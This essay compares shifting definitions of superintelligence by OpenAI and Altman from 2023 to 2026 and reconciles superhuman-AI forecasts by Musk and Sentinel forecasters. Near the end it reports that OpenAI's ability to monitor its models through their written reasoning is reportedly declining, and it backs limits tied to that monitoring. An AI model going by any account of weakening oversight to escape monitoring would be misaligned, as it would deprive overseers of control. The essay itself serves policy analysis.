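- May 2023: OpenAI described superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and thought AI could match a large corporation's output within ten years.
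- June 2025: Altman described the goal as "a brain for the world", which The Digital Insider's *Sam Altman, OpenAI* takes to mean systems that exceed human capabilities across domains.
- August 2025: Altman imagined a system that did better research than OpenAI's whole team and ran the company better than he could.
- September 2025: Altman spoke of scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own.
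- November 2025: OpenAI used the word with no human baseline, and admitted not knowing how to think about AI that could do tasks "that would take a person centuries".
- February 2026: Altman predicted that data centres could soon hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than everything outside them.
- 6 April 2026: OpenAI's policy paper set the bar at the smartest humans assisted by AI, in the opening that Patheos reprints.
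- 26 April 2026: Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, warned of a few companies "using and controlling superintelligence", again with no baseline.
- September 2026: Pachocki wrote that machine intelligence is "not directly comparable" to human intelligence.
- 30 November 2026: Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

These definitions could be successive revisions of one idea, each correcting the last. The wording of 6 April 2026 is the best candidate for such a correction. Five months earlier, OpenAI had noted that AI could already outperform the smartest humans in some intellectual competitions. AI would therefore have partly met a definition that required only outperforming those humans on the day OpenAI published it, and letting the humans use AI sets a higher standard. But the timing could be a coincidence, and Altman used "superintelligence"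 without this baseline only 20 days later.

Most of the other definitions can't be revisions of one another, because an AI could meet either of two without meeting the other. For example, the May 2023 definition requires an AI to match a corporation's output, while the 6 April 2026 definition requires it to do better work than the smartest humans using AI. Enough copies of a competent expert would match the corporation's output, but those humans would still do better work. A single slow AI could do better work than any of them and still produce much less than a corporation.

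Under OpenAI's April definition, a superintelligence must outperform people who are using AI. In September, Pachocki instead compared people using AI with experts working without it, warning of a world where a few people operating a large computer could do what would once have taken "thousands of experts". If a few people with an AI can replace a corporation, the AI may still need those people, so it could create the danger Pachocki describes without meeting the April definition.

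The phrase about centuries also implies a comparison with an organisation. If a task would take one person 300 years and people can divide it perfectly, 300 people can finish it in a year. AI that could do such tasks would match a medium-sized company, which is a much lower bar than matching one of the world's largest corporations.

The differences make more sense given each document's purpose. In 2023, OpenAI wanted an international authority, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee any project above a certain level of capability and leave smaller projects alone. A comparison with a giant corporation suits that purpose because it indicates power on a scale that governments already worry about. The April 2026 paper was about jobs and the economy, where it matters whether a person can still add something to an AI's work. The November 2026 proposal was about control.

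Even the limits OpenAI proposed in 2023 and 2026 work differently. One idea in its 2023 post was that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. That rule needs no human baseline, because it compares this year's AI with last year's. If the cap were 10 points a year on some scale, AI could gain 50 points in five years, regardless of how human abilities had changed. Under the 2026 proposal, the permitted level depends on human abilities, so AI could advance further if they grew and might have to stop if they didn't.

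Pachocki's essay shows that if the two kinds of intelligence are not directly comparable, a company can't measure how far one exceeds the other. That is a good reason to base the first limit on whether people can still monitor the models, as OpenAI wants to. OpenAI might reach that limit soon because, according to the essay, its ability to monitor its models by reading their written reasoning is already declining.

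OpenAI could now announce superintelligence under one of its past wordings and deny it under another, so a reader of any such announcement would need to know which wording applied. The disproof of the Poincaré conjecture arguably meets Altman's wording of September 2025, since topologists had not managed it on their own, though the model built on their work. Nobody has shown that the same model could run OpenAI or match a large corporation, as other wordings require. A defender of OpenAI could say that all these phrases mean AI far beyond people and that the details don't matter at such a distance, but that argument was more reasonable in 2023, when AI was well short of every one of them.

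### Two dates that don't conflict

The same problem affects forecasts. Musk said in Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026. The median forecaster at Sentinel expected AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task in 2031. If a headline calls both "superhuman AI", the forecasts seem to disagree by five years, even though they describe different levels of ability.

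If Musk meant a higher average than any individual, both can be right. An AI that is much better than the best human at every task must also have a higher average than anyone, so Sentinel's event can't happen before Musk's. It can happen years later. For any year,

P(Sentinel's event by then) ≤ P(Musk's event by then).

A forecaster who gives the harder event a 50 percent chance by 2031 must give the easier one at least a 50 percent chance by then, and could give it 95 percent by the end of 2026 without contradiction.

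If Musk meant better than the best person at everything, the two definitions differ only by the word "much", and most of the apparent disagreement is real. To agree with both dates, someone would have to believe that AI will take about five years to go from just beating the best human at every task to beating them by a wide margin. That is possible, but anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development would probably think five years is too long.

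Forecasters who put the easier event later do disagree, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts did with Sentinel's.

Altman's forecast that data centres could hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028 is about a total, while Sentinel's is about the best person at each task. Neither event implies the other, and either could come first, so the dates alone don't show whether Altman and Sentinel's forecasters disagree. To find out, someone would have to ask each of them for a date for the other's event.
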